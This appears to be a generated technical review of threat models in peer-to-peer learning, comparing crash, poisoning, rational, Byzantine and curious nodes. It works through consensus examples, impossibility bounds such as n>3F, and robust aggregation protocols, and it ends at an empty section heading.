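# Byzantine and non-Byzantine adversaries in peer-to-peer learning: how the threat assumption changes the protocol

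## Peer-to-peer learning and the adversaries it may face

In peer-to-peer learning, also called decentralised learning, many machines train one model together without a central server. Each machine, or node, holds its own data and its own copy of the model. It trains that copy on its own data, sends the result to the few nodes it is connected to, and blends their copies into its own. Over many rounds the copies converge, without any machine sharing its raw data.

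In federated learning, the better-known alternative, every node sends its updates to a server, which combines them. Designers drop the server for several reasons. It is a single point of failure, as Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) note in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*. It also gives whoever runs it control over the training objective, the model architecture and the rule for combining updates, as Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *Giskard*. Even inside a data centre, the server can become a bottleneck because it has to collect results from every other machine.

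But a server can also inspect the messages it receives. Without one, each node has to judge a handful of incoming messages alone, and what it should guard against depends on what a faulty or hostile participant can do. Designers have to decide in advance what they assume such a participant can do, and these assumptions form the protocol's threat model.

### One round of decentralised gradient descent

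Let there be $n$ nodes, and let $f_i(x)$ measure how badly a model $x$ fits the data of node $i$. The aim is the model that minimises the average cost

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x).$$

No node can compute this average, because none sees the others' data. Decentralised gradient descent approaches the minimum in repeated rounds of three steps, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, set out as local update, model exchange and model aggregation. In round $k$, node $i$ first computes the gradient of its own cost, the direction in which that cost rises fastest, and moves its model a small distance the other way:

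$$x_i^{k+1/2}=x_i^{k}-\gamma\,\nabla f_i(x_i^{k}).$$

The number $\gamma$ is the step size. The node then sends the updated model to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it replaces its model by a weighted average of everything it holds:

$$x_i^{k+1}=\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,x_j^{k+1/2}.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model, and it is zero unless the two are neighbours or the same node. These weights form the mixing matrix $W$. Some versions average first and subtract the gradient afterwards.

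The standard analysis requires a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, meaning that no weight is negative and every row and column sums to one. The row condition makes each node's new model a weighted average of the models it holds. The column condition gives every node the same total influence over the network, so mixing preserves the network average, as *LoDAdaC* (2026) states in its assumptions.

A small case shows the effect. Four nodes stand in a ring, each connected to the next and node 4 connected back to node 1. Their "models" are the single numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12. Each node gives weight one half to its own number and one quarter to each neighbour's. Leaving out the gradient step for the moment, node 1 moves from 0 to ½·0 + ¼·4 + ¼·12 = 4, and the whole ring develops like this:

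| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 1 |

The average stays at 6 while the disagreement halves with every further round. This factor of one half depends on the mixing matrix and is usually written $\rho=\lVert W-J\rVert_2$, where $J$ is the matrix whose entries all equal $1/n$. The nodes reach agreement whenever $\rho$ is below one, and they reach it faster when $\rho$ is smaller. If all four nodes were connected to each other and every weight were one quarter, $\rho$ would be zero and the nodes would agree after a single round.

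This kind of repeated averaging is called gossip averaging. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic randomised version, in which nodes wake up at their own times and average with one randomly chosen neighbour. The error still shrinks exponentially, and does so faster in well-connected networks. Work on decentralised averaging goes back at least to John Tsitsiklis's 1984 thesis.

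With the gradient step restored, the nodes' private data are 0, 4, 8 and 12, and a node whose number is $a_i$ has cost $f_i(x)=\tfrac12(x-a_i)^2$. The average cost is lowest at 6. In each round, the gradient pulls every node towards its own number and the averaging pulls the nodes together. With a fixed step size of 0.1, nodes 1 and 2 settle at about 5.64 and nodes 3 and 4 at about 6.36, so they are close to 6 but do not agree. Shrinking the step size over time closes the gap. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, restate the general result that, for convex costs with bounded slopes in a strongly connected network with doubly stochastic weights, all nodes converge to the same minimiser if the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum.

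The column condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose three nodes in a line each compute a plain average of their own value and their neighbours' values. The middle node has 3/7 of the influence on the result and the outer two have 2/7 each, so starting values of 0, 7 and 0 lead to agreement on 3, although their average is 2.33. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026) states that neighbour averaging of this kind is doubly stochastic exactly when all nodes have the same weighted number of connections. With gradient steps added, the network minimises a weighted sum of costs in which the well-connected node counts for more. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Peng and colleagues use in their experiments, corrects this by giving the link between two nodes the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. Each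 node keeps the remaining weight for itself. On the three-node line, both links get weight one third, the outer nodes keep two thirds of their own value, and the nodes agree on the true average.

All of this assumes that every node follows the protocol. If node 4 in the ring instead ignores the values it receives and always sends 12, the other three nodes hold 6, 5 and 8 after two rounds of averaging and keep rising toward 12. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that, in general, every other node converges to whatever constant such a node sends, provided that its messages can reach the whole network, directly or through other nodes, and the gradient steps shrink to zero.

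### What a bad node may do

The table lists the stubborn node alongside the other adversaries distinguished in the literature, roughly from the most restricted to the least, with curious adversaries in a separate group at the end.

| Adversary | What its neighbours receive | Special case of |
|---|---|---|
| Crash fault | Correct messages, then nothing | Byzantine |
| Label poisoning | Models trained by the rules on false labels | Data poisoning |
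| Data poisoning | Models trained by the rules on corrupted data | Malicious (restricted sense) |
| Malicious (restricted sense) | Any value, the same one for every neighbour | Byzantine |
| Rational | Whatever maximises a known benefit | Byzantine, for any single node |
| Byzantine | Anything, including conflicting messages | None |
| Honest-but-curious | Correct messages throughout | Separate dimension |

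A node with a crash fault follows the protocol until it stops, and then sends nothing. It may stop halfway through a round, having sent its last model to only some neighbours, but it never sends false information. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, treat both crash and Byzantine faults and set a different learning goal for each, because a crash removes a node's data, whereas a Byzantine node can also distort how other nodes use theirs.

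In data poisoning, a node follows the protocol faithfully but uses corrupted data. Label poisoning is the narrower case in which only the labels are wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of social media users who help train a content moderation model and deliberately mark harmful posts as safe. In their experiments on handwritten digits, one of ten nodes changes every label *b* to 9 − *b*. The restriction to labels matters because it limits how much a node can distort the gradient. For softmax regression, a standard classifier, the gap between a label-poisoned gradient and the honest average is bounded, but no such bound exists for a node that can fabricate its data or its model.

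Research on resilient consensus studies how nodes can agree on a value despite bad neighbours, and it uses "malicious" in a restricted sense. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) defines a malicious node as one that departs from the update rule but still broadcasts the same value to all its neighbours, as a radio transmitter does. A data-poisoning node follows the protocol by computing one model per round and sending it to everyone, so a malicious node can reproduce anything it does. A Byzantine node can also equivocate, which means sending different values to different neighbours in the same round. This is possible when nodes communicate over separate wires. In the ring, for example, node 4 could send 12 to node 1 and −12 to node 3.

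The term "Byzantine" comes from a story about generals. In the late 1970s, researchers at SRI International were designing a computer that would keep working when some of its processors failed, even if a faulty processor reported different things to different parts of the machine. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot withstand even one such fault, contrary to the general assumption of the time. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) named the problem after a story in which several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". Lamport has recalled that he first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might one day read the paper.

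A Byzantine node may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by colluding with other nodes and sending different messages to different neighbours. The deviation need not be intentional, so a processor that malfunctions because of a bad voltage also counts. The model is useful because a guarantee proved against it covers every behaviour a node could show, including crashes and poisoned data. However, such a guarantee must allow for more harm than one that covers only data poisoning. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that some Byzantine attacks cause a strictly larger generalisation error (the gap between performance on training data and on new data) than any data-poisoning attack can.

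### Nodes that cheat when it pays

Rational nodes are harder to place in this order, because their motive is what restricts them. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built a backup service in which users store one another's files, and classified its nodes as Byzantine, altruistic or rational. An altruistic node follows the protocol even when it would gain by cheating. A rational node deviates if and only if doing so raises its net utility, which is the benefits of taking part minus costs such as computation, bandwidth and any penalties.

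What cheating can bring in peer-to-peer learning is easy to compute. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, analyse nodes that jointly estimate the mean of their data, where one node multiplies its own gradient by a factor $a>1$ in every round. In the long run its squared error relative to its own data falls to

$$\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2$$

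times the honest value, with $N$ the number of nodes. Apply this to the ring with data 0, 4, 8 and 12. If node 4 triples its gradient, the network settles at (0 + 4 + 8 + 3·12)/6 = 8 in place of 6. Node 4's squared distance from its own number drops from 36 to 16, a factor of 4/9 as the formula predicts, and the average squared error over all four nodes rises by 4. A node may also add noise to its gradients, which suits a firm that wants its competitors' models to be worse. Payment creates a further motive: Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, consider systems that reward nodes for accepted contributions, where the profitable course is to get a contribution accepted, whatever its quality.

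A Byzantine node might do anything a rational node might do. Assuming that nodes are rational helps only if the designer knows roughly what they gain and lose. *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games* (2025), which concerns a classic problem of selecting nodes in a network, states that with arbitrary utilities, rational nodes behave much like Byzantine ones and the problem becomes trivially impossible. Aiyer and colleagues likewise classify a node as Byzantine if it pursues a utility unknown to the designer, for instance one that values harm to other users.

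A Byzantine-tolerant protocol does not automatically handle rational nodes. The inclusions in the table compare what a single node may do, with the number of bad nodes held fixed. Byzantine-tolerant protocols need a limit on that number, but selfishness may have no such limit, because every node might gain by cheating. Aiyer and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine and that all the rest may be rational.

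### Curiosity as a separate dimension

An honest-but-curious node sends exactly what an honest node would, but draws conclusions from what it receives. In the ring, node 1 learns its neighbours' numbers, 4 and 12, in the first exchange. In the second, node 2 sends its updated value, which is again 4. If node 1 knows the weights, it can write 4 = ½·4 + ¼·0 + ¼·*x* and solve for *x* = 8, the private number of node 3, to which it is not connected. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) develops this idea into working attacks that treat each message as an equation in the unknown private values. They reconstruct data from non-neighbours under gradient descent as well as plain averaging. The result is more troubling because the paper calls honest-but-curious nodes the weakest type of attacker.

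The ladder from crash to Byzantine ranks what a node sends, while curiosity concerns what a node does with what it receives, so the two can occur in any combination. A node that is only curious does not harm the model, and inspecting its messages could not expose it. A protocol can also keep the model accurate in the presence of Byzantine nodes and still let each of them read its neighbours' updates in full. *Private Learning on Networks* (2016) considers pure curiosity, with adversaries who want the joint optimisation to succeed. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025) does the same for nodes that pass a model around a ring, and expressly excludes poisoning, manipulation and free-riding. Touat and colleagues consider corrupted nodes that may attack the accuracy of the result and the privacy of the other participants at the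 same time.

### Number, knowledge, collusion and signatures

A threat model must also limit the number of adversaries. In the F-total model, at most F nodes in the whole network are adversarial. In the F-local model, at most F neighbours of any honest node are adversarial. Every F-total set of adversaries is also F-local, but in a large network an F-local set can contain far more than F adversaries. For example, in a ring of 300 nodes where every third node is adversarial, each honest node has exactly one adversarial neighbour, so the set of 100 adversaries is 1-local. Tolerance of F-local adversaries is therefore a considerably stronger guarantee than tolerance of F-total adversaries.

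Other works count adversaries as a proportion of nodes. Touat and colleagues require that fewer than a quarter of all nodes be Byzantine. Peng and colleagues separate the global share of poisoned nodes from the local share, which is the largest share in any honest node's neighbourhood, including the node itself. The two shares can differ widely. If one node in a network of ten is poisoned, the global share is a tenth, but the local share is half if an honest node has the poisoned node as its only neighbour. In each case the number is an assumption, which Yang and colleagues describe as typically a crude upper bound because nobody knows the true count.

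Threat models also specify what the adversary knows. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) observes that earlier work rarely defined the Byzantine attack mathematically, and adopts the most precise definition it found, which was written for a system with a server. That adversary is omniscient, meaning it knows every node's data and algorithm at all times, but it cannot alter the output of honest nodes or delay their messages. Sundaram and Gharesifard give their attacker comparable knowledge and let it study the network and every node's private cost function before choosing which nodes to corrupt. Few real attackers know this much, but a guarantee that holds against one who does also holds against less informed attackers. Cryptographic protocols need some limit on the adversary. Touat and colleagues assume an adversary with bounded computing power, so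 it cannot break encryption, and require it to pick its nodes before the protocol starts.

Most Byzantine models allow adversaries to collude, but more restricted models differ on whether they can. In the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues, rational nodes act alone, and any that collude count as Byzantine. Curious nodes can collude by pooling what they have seen.

The last setting is authentication, which can be weak or strong. With what Lamport and colleagues called oral messages, a receiver knows who sent it a message directly but can't prove this to anyone else, so a traitor can misreport what a third party said. Signed messages prevent this. Agreement among the generals requires more than two thirds of them to be loyal when messages are oral, but is possible with any number of traitors when signatures are unforgeable. How strong a signature must be also depends on the adversary. Lamport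 has pointed out that a simple code is enough against random hardware failure, and that engineers rejected the less resource-intensive signed protocols because they were thinking of the resource-intensive signatures needed against an intelligent opponent.

### How usage varies

Terminology varies between authors. Touat and colleagues call every adversarial party Byzantine. Peng and colleagues use "malicious attacks" as a general term that includes label poisoning, while for Lee and Panagou a malicious agent may send any value but must send the same one to all its neighbours. Papers call honest nodes "regular", "normal", "good" or "non-faulty". Even the meanings of "distributed" and "decentralised" are swapped from one author to the next.

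From here on, *Byzantine* means arbitrary deviation, including collusion and equivocation. A *non-Byzantine adversary* is any faulty or hostile node whose behaviour the designers assume to be restricted in some stated way, and *malicious* refers only to a node that must send everyone the same value. These terms describe the behaviour a protocol is designed to handle, so a node that merely crashes still counts towards the limit of F in a protocol built for Byzantine nodes, because the designers had to allow for worse behaviour.

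## What peers can still learn when some stop or lie

When every node works correctly, the goal is to find the model that minimises the average of all $n$ private costs. No algorithm can guarantee this if nodes may fail. If a node crashes before sending its first message, the others learn nothing about its cost. If a node lies, the others cannot tell its invented cost from a real one.

Su and Vaidya therefore replaced the original goal with two weaker ones, one for crash faults and one for Byzantine faults, and gave algorithms that achieve them. They assume that every node can send messages directly to every other node, that messages arrive on time and that the model is a single number. Below, $F$ is the largest number of faulty nodes that the protocol must tolerate, $H$ is the set of nodes that never fail, and $h$ is the number of nodes in $H$.

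### The goal when nodes can crash

For crash faults, the surviving nodes must agree on a value that minimises

$$C\Big(\sum_{i\in H} f_i(x)+\sum_{i\notin H}\alpha_i f_i(x)\Big),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1.$$

The constant $C$ makes the weights sum to one and does not affect where the minimum lies. Every surviving node has the same weight, and a crashed node has a fraction $\alpha_i$ of that weight, which depends on when it crashed.

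Four nodes hold the private numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12 from the ring example, with costs $\tfrac12(x-a_i)^2$, but now every node is connected to every other. If node 4 crashes, the goal allows any answer of the form $(12+12\alpha)/(3+\alpha)$, from 4, the optimum of the three survivors, to 6, the optimum of all four.

The algorithm needs one message per node per round. Each node computes the gradient of its cost at its current value and sends both numbers to everyone. It then averages the gradient steps of all the nodes it has heard from:

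$$x_j^{k+1}=\frac{1}{|R_j^k|}\sum_{i\in R_j^k}\big(x_i^k-\gamma_k\nabla f_i(x_i^k)\big).$$

Here $R_j^k$ is the set of nodes whose messages reached node $j$ in round $k$, including node $j$ itself. Each node divides by the number of messages that arrived, so it does not need to work out which nodes have crashed. Su and Vaidya prove that the surviving nodes converge to a common value and that this value approaches the set of allowed answers. The proof requires shrinking step sizes and convex costs with bounded slopes, so the parabolas in the example would have to become straight lines far from the data.

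Suppose each node starts at its own number, and node 4 crashes in the first round after its message reaches only node 1. Node 1 averages four numbers and gets 6, while nodes 2 and 3 average three numbers and get 4. In the second round, the three survivors all receive the same three messages. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient steps turn 6, 4 and 4 into 5.4, 4 and 4.4, and each survivor computes the average, 4.6, which is the optimum when node 4 has a weight of about 0.24 and each survivor has a weight of 1. The survivors agree exactly from then on, and further training moves them toward 4, so node 4's influence fades.

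This algorithm has no defence against lies, because it averages whatever arrives. If node 4 sends the value 1,000 with a gradient of zero in the first round, the honest nodes jump to 253. Node 4 can also keep nodes 1 and 2 from ever agreeing by sending 1,000 to one and −1,000 to the other in every round. By contrast, $F$ crashes disturb at most $F$ rounds, because each crash can make the survivors' messages differ in only one round.

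### The goal when nodes can lie

For Byzantine faults, the honest nodes must agree on a value that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in H}\alpha_i f_i(x),\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i\in H}\alpha_i=1.$$

The goal excludes the cost functions of Byzantine nodes because nobody can check them, but some honest nodes may lose their influence too. Su and Vaidya's Byzantine algorithm guarantees that at least $h-F$ of the $h$ honest nodes each have a weight of at least $1/(2(h-F))$. The remaining honest nodes, up to $F$ of them, may have no weight.

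Su and Vaidya (2015) prove in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* that no algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than $h-F$ honest nodes. For example, with four nodes and $F=1$, three might have costs that are lowest at 0 while the fourth reports a cost that is lowest at 100. If the fourth node is lying, every honest cost is lowest at 0, so a protocol that tolerates one liar must answer 0. If the fourth node is honest, the others receive the same messages and must give the same answer, so the fourth node gets no weight. If each cost is the squared distance from its lowest point, weighting all four nodes equally would have given 25.

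The Byzantine goal guarantees less accuracy than the crash goal in every run, whether or not anyone attacks. With the numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12, if node 4 is Byzantine, at least two of the three honest nodes have a weight of a quarter or more, so the answer may fall anywhere from 1 to 7. The crash goal allowed only 4 to 6. If all four nodes are honest, the Byzantine goal allows anything from 2 to 10, although the crash algorithm would have found exactly 6.

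The added traffic is small by comparison. The Byzantine algorithm also needs only one message per node per round. The main difference is that each node discards the most extreme values and gradients it receives. The algorithm requires $n>3F$. Su and Vaidya derive this limit from Byzantine agreement, because any algorithm that brought honest nodes to a common optimum could also settle a vote among generals. Each general would turn a vote of 0 or 1 into the objective function $(x-\text{vote})^2$ and round the common answer to get the decision.

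### Why an exact algorithm can be steered

If one node never changes its value, all the others converge to that value, as they did in the ring example when node 4 kept sending 12. In each round, an honest node's new distance from 12 is the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' previous distances. Node 4's distance is always zero, so in the long run the honest nodes' distances shrink by about 15% per round. Node 4 gives all its weight to itself while its two neighbours still give it a quarter each, so its column in the mixing matrix sums to 1.5 and the matrix is no longer doubly stochastic.

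Gradient steps pull each honest node back toward its own data, but the step sizes must shrink to zero for the nodes to reach the exact optimum when all of them are honest. The weight on node 4, the stubborn node, stays at a quarter, so as the steps shrink, the honest nodes converge to its value.

Sundaram and Gharesifard accept that a suitable check might catch an adversary whose value never changes, but they prove that no check can catch a more careful one. If an algorithm always finds the exact minimiser of the average cost when all nodes are honest, a single adversary can make every node converge to any value it chooses without being detectable. This holds for every such algorithm, provided that the private costs may be any convex functions with bounded subgradients (slopes, extended to functions with corners).

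For the proof, let node $n$ be the adversary and $\bar{x}$ its target value. It knows the other nodes' costs, so it can add up their slopes at $\bar{x}$ and invent a convex cost $g$ whose slope there is the negative of that sum. The slopes of all $n$ costs now cancel at $\bar{x}$, so $\bar{x}$ minimises the average cost. Node $n$ then follows the algorithm as though $g were its real cost. The honest nodes receive the same messages as they would in a network where every node was honest and node $n$'s cost was $g$. The algorithm must return $\bar{x}$ in that network, so it must return $\bar{x}$ here as well. No test can expose node $n$, because an honest node with cost $g$ would have behaved identically.

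For example, four honest nodes have costs $(x-a)^2$ with $a$ equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their joint optimum is 2.5. A fifth node tries to move the result to 100. The slope of $(x-a)^2$ is $2(x-a)$, so the honest slopes at 100 are 198, 196, 194 and 192, which add up to 780. To cancel these, the fifth node needs a cost with a slope of −780 at 100. If its cost is $(x-b)^2$, then $2(100-b)=-780$, which gives $b=490$. The fifth node runs the protocol as if its own optimum were 490, and the network settles on (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 490)/5 = 100. The node follows every rule of the protocol, so poisoned data alone is enough for this attack.

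These parabolas fall outside the theorem because their slopes grow without limit, but replacing each parabola with a straight line far beyond 490 brings the example within the theorem and leaves the attack unchanged. The bound on the slopes must still be generous, and Sundaram and Gharesifard let the attacker's invented cost be as steep as the attack requires. If the honest nodes knew that no cost could have a slope above 1, as with costs of the form $|x-a|$, a liar could move the answer far less. The four honest slopes add up to 2 between 3 and 4, and to 4 beyond that. One liar can cancel only 1, so it could not move the answer past 3. Limiting each node's pull is one of the ideas behind the robust filters in the next section.

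A designer who wants resilience must therefore either accept inexact answers, even when every node is honest, or assume more about the nodes' cost functions. Su and Vaidya accept inexact answers, as do Sundaram and Gharesifard, in whose protocol nodes ignore their most extreme neighbours. On suitable networks, that protocol guarantees only that the honest nodes end up within the range of their individual optima, which is between 1 and 4 in the example.

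### Recovering the exact answer from redundant costs

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, prove that the exact honest optimum is recoverable if and only if the honest nodes' costs are redundant enough. For convex, differentiable costs, this condition, which they call $2F$-redundancy, means that a point minimises the total cost of all honest nodes exactly when it minimises the total cost of any $n-2F$ of them. The result holds for any finite number of parameters, whereas they note that earlier one-parameter algorithms do not extend easily to larger models.

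For example, four sensors might try to locate an object at the point (3, 5) when one of them may be Byzantine. The sensors measure $x$, $y$, $x+y$ and $x-y$, and each one's cost is its squared error. No sensor can locate the object alone, because its cost is zero along a whole line of points. But any two of these lines cross only at (3, 5), and $n-2F$ is 2, so the condition holds. If the second sensor falsely reports that $y$ is 9, the other three lines still meet at (3, 5), and no other point lies on three lines.

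The same reasoning shows why redundancy is sufficient in general. The nodes look for a point that minimises the reported costs of at least $n-F$ nodes. The honest optimum passes this test. Any other point that passes must minimise the costs of at least $n-2F$ honest nodes, because at most $F$ reports are false. By redundancy, that point is also an honest optimum. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) bases a decentralised algorithm on this idea of intersecting the nodes' sets of minimisers.

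To show that redundancy is also necessary, Gupta and Vaidya compare two runs that look the same. In one run, all nodes are honest, so the output must minimise the sum of all $n$ costs. In the other, node $i$ is a liar that behaves exactly as it did in the first run. The output must be the same, but now it has to minimise the sum of the other $n-1$ costs. The total gradient at the output is therefore zero with or without node $i$, so node $i$'s own gradient is zero there. Since this is true for every node, a single model must be best for all of them.

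Redundancy is a demanding condition. No value minimises both $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-2)^2$, so the five-node example fails it. If each cost has only one minimiser, redundancy means that every node could have found the answer alone. Cooperation helps the sensors only because each sensor's cost has many minimisers.

In machine learning, the condition holds for expected costs when all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, say this is rare in practice, and *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) also calls the condition hard to meet. Liu and colleagues therefore relax it, requiring only that removing up to $F$ nodes from any group of $n-F$ moves the group's optimum by at most a distance $\epsilon$. They measure an algorithm's error as the distance from its output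 to the optimum of any $n-F$ honest nodes. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ only if the relaxed condition holds, and that an error of at most $2\epsilon$ is achievable when it does.

For the numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12 with $F=1$, the worst case is the group 0, 8 and 12, whose optimum moves from 6.67 to 10 when it loses the node holding 0. So $\epsilon$ is 3.33, and the achievable guarantee is an error of at most 6.67. That is more than half the distance between the smallest and largest numbers, so the guarantee is of little use for data this varied. The guarantee tightens as the nodes' data become more alike.

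Without a server, all of these results also need $n>3F$. When that condition holds, the nodes can imitate a trusted server by using Byzantine broadcast, a procedure that ensures all honest nodes receive the same message from each sender. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) adapts gradient descent to redundant cost functions on a fully connected network.

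### When messages arrive late

Everything so far has assumed that messages arrive on time, so a missing message shows that its sender is faulty. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but may take any length of time, so peers cannot tell whether a silent node has stopped or is only slow. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) assumes an asynchronous network for devices with intermittent connections.

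Su and Vaidya show that the crash goal cannot be met under these conditions, even though no node lies. Suppose node 4 is healthy but its messages are always late. The other three cannot wait indefinitely, since node 4 may have crashed, so they continue without it and settle on the answer 4. But node 4 never crashed, so the crash goal gives it full weight and requires the answer 6.

Su and Vaidya's asynchronous algorithm for crash faults lets each node continue as soon as it has $n-F$ messages, including its own. Up to $F$ healthy nodes may then lose their influence. Byzantine faults cause the same kind of loss when messages arrive on time. Su and Vaidya expect a further loss when faults are Byzantine and messages are late, but they conjecture, without proving it, that a more elaborate exchange of messages can still protect the weights of $h-2F$ honest nodes.

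| Faults | Messages | Influence that nodes keep |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | On time | Equal weight for every survivor, partial weight for crashed nodes |
| Crash | Any delay | Weight of at least 1/*n* for at least *n* − *F* nodes |
| Byzantine | On time | Weight of at least 1/(2(*h* − *F*)) for at least *h* − *F* honest nodes |
| Byzantine | Any delay | The same minimum weight for *h* − 2*F* honest nodes (conjectured) |

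Late messages also affect how many liars a network can withstand. The standard argument comes from research on keeping copies of a service consistent, the subject of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999). The University of Maryland's course notes on the paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence (Castro and Liskov)*, give the argument in a few lines.

If up to three of ten nodes may be Byzantine, a node can safely wait for seven messages, because at least seven nodes are honest and their messages will arrive eventually. It cannot safely wait for an eighth, because three Byzantine nodes might never send anything. But the three missing nodes may be honest and slow, in which case the seven messages include three false ones from Byzantine nodes. The other four are honest, so honest messages are still in the majority.

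With nine nodes and three liars, a node can wait for only six messages, and three of those may be lies. In general, with $n$ nodes and $F$ liars, a node waits for $n-F$ messages, of which $F$ may be false. An honest majority among those messages requires $n-2F>F$, or $n>3F$.

This is the same limit as in the generals' problem with unsigned messages, but signatures cannot remove it here because a node has to decide without hearing from $F$ of its honest peers.

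### Learning without deadlines

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, designed protocols for these conditions. The loss functions need not be convex, so the results cover neural networks. The adversary controls all the Byzantine nodes, can make them send conflicting messages to different peers, and can delay any honest message for any finite time.

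Exact agreement is impossible in such a network, so the nodes aim for a weaker goal called averaging agreement. Each honest node starts with a vector, such as a gradient. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two of these vectors. After the exchange, the largest distance must be at most $\Delta/2^N$, where $N$ is a number that the nodes choose in advance. The average of the honest vectors must also move by no more than $C\Delta$, where the constant $C$ measures how far the adversary can shift the result.

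In each round of learning, every node computes a gradient from its own data, and the nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients. Each node takes a step along its resulting vector, and the nodes then run averaging agreement on their models to keep them from drifting apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this brings the honest nodes to nearly identical models, at which the gradient of the average honest cost is no larger than about $CK$. Here $K$ measures heterogeneity as the largest difference between two honest nodes' gradients at the same model. The gradient can be made as small as desired if all the nodes' data come from one distribution, but otherwise some error remains, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

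They also prove the converse, that any protocol for this kind of learning yields one for averaging agreement with almost the same $C$. The limits on averaging agreement therefore also apply to learning. For example, no asynchronous protocol works when $n\le 3F$.

They offer two protocols. In minimum-diameter averaging, each node collects vectors from its peers, drops the $F$ whose removal leaves the others most tightly clustered, and averages those that remain. The other protocol combines reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean. Nodes relay what they receive, so a Byzantine node can get only one vector accepted per round. They keep relaying until any two honest nodes have enough vectors in common. For each parameter, each node then discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values and averages the rest.

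| | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed, any delay | 6*F* + 1 | 3*F* + 1 |
| Byzantine nodes tolerated among ten, any delay | 1 | 3 |
| Nodes needed, messages on time | 4*F* + 1 | 2*F* + 1 |
| *C* for 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, any delay | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The last row follows from their formulas, which imply that no asynchronous protocol could achieve a $C$ below 0.02 in that case. Reliable broadcast tolerates as many liars as any protocol can, but its guarantee is much looser when liars are few. Minimum-diameter averaging comes close to the best possible accuracy, but it needs about twice as many nodes for each liar, and its search for the tightest group takes time exponential in the number of vectors. A faster variant, in which each node discards the vectors furthest from its own, needs $7F+1$ nodes.

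The $2F+1$ figure for punctual messages is lower than the $3F+1$ that Su and Vaidya require under the same timing, and it can hold only if signatures or some other means prevent equivocation. With unsigned messages, equivocation alone makes agreement impossible once a third of the nodes are Byzantine.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how much this protection slows training, using image classifiers on ten machines with $F=1$. For large models, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all nodes had similar data, and the slowdown nearly tripled when their data differed. Reliable broadcast slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten, and by twice as much again with differing data. Small models slowed more, because ordinary training had left much of the communication network's capacity unused and the extra rounds of messages filled it. The tests did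 not measure resistance to attack, and the code was not optimised. The researchers also warn that filtering outliers may silence minorities with very different views, as in the earlier example of the lone honest node at 100.

Later work has looked for better ways to approximate the honest average. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) gives an algorithm that tolerates the maximum number of Byzantine nodes under either kind of timing. Its error is at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times that of the best possible algorithm, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 2,000. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) shows that nodes may fail to converge if they repeatedly take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors received, even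 though it resists outliers.

All these protocols work in numbered rounds, and in each round a node counts at most one message from each sender. Some server-based systems drop rounds and apply each update as it arrives, so a Byzantine participant can flood the system with updates. Honest updates are then based on a model that is long out of date by the time the server applies them. Earlier analyses avoided the problem by assuming a known limit on most delays or on the share of Byzantine updates. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) proposes an algorithm that needs neither assumption.

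## Combining neighbours' models: averaging and robust filters

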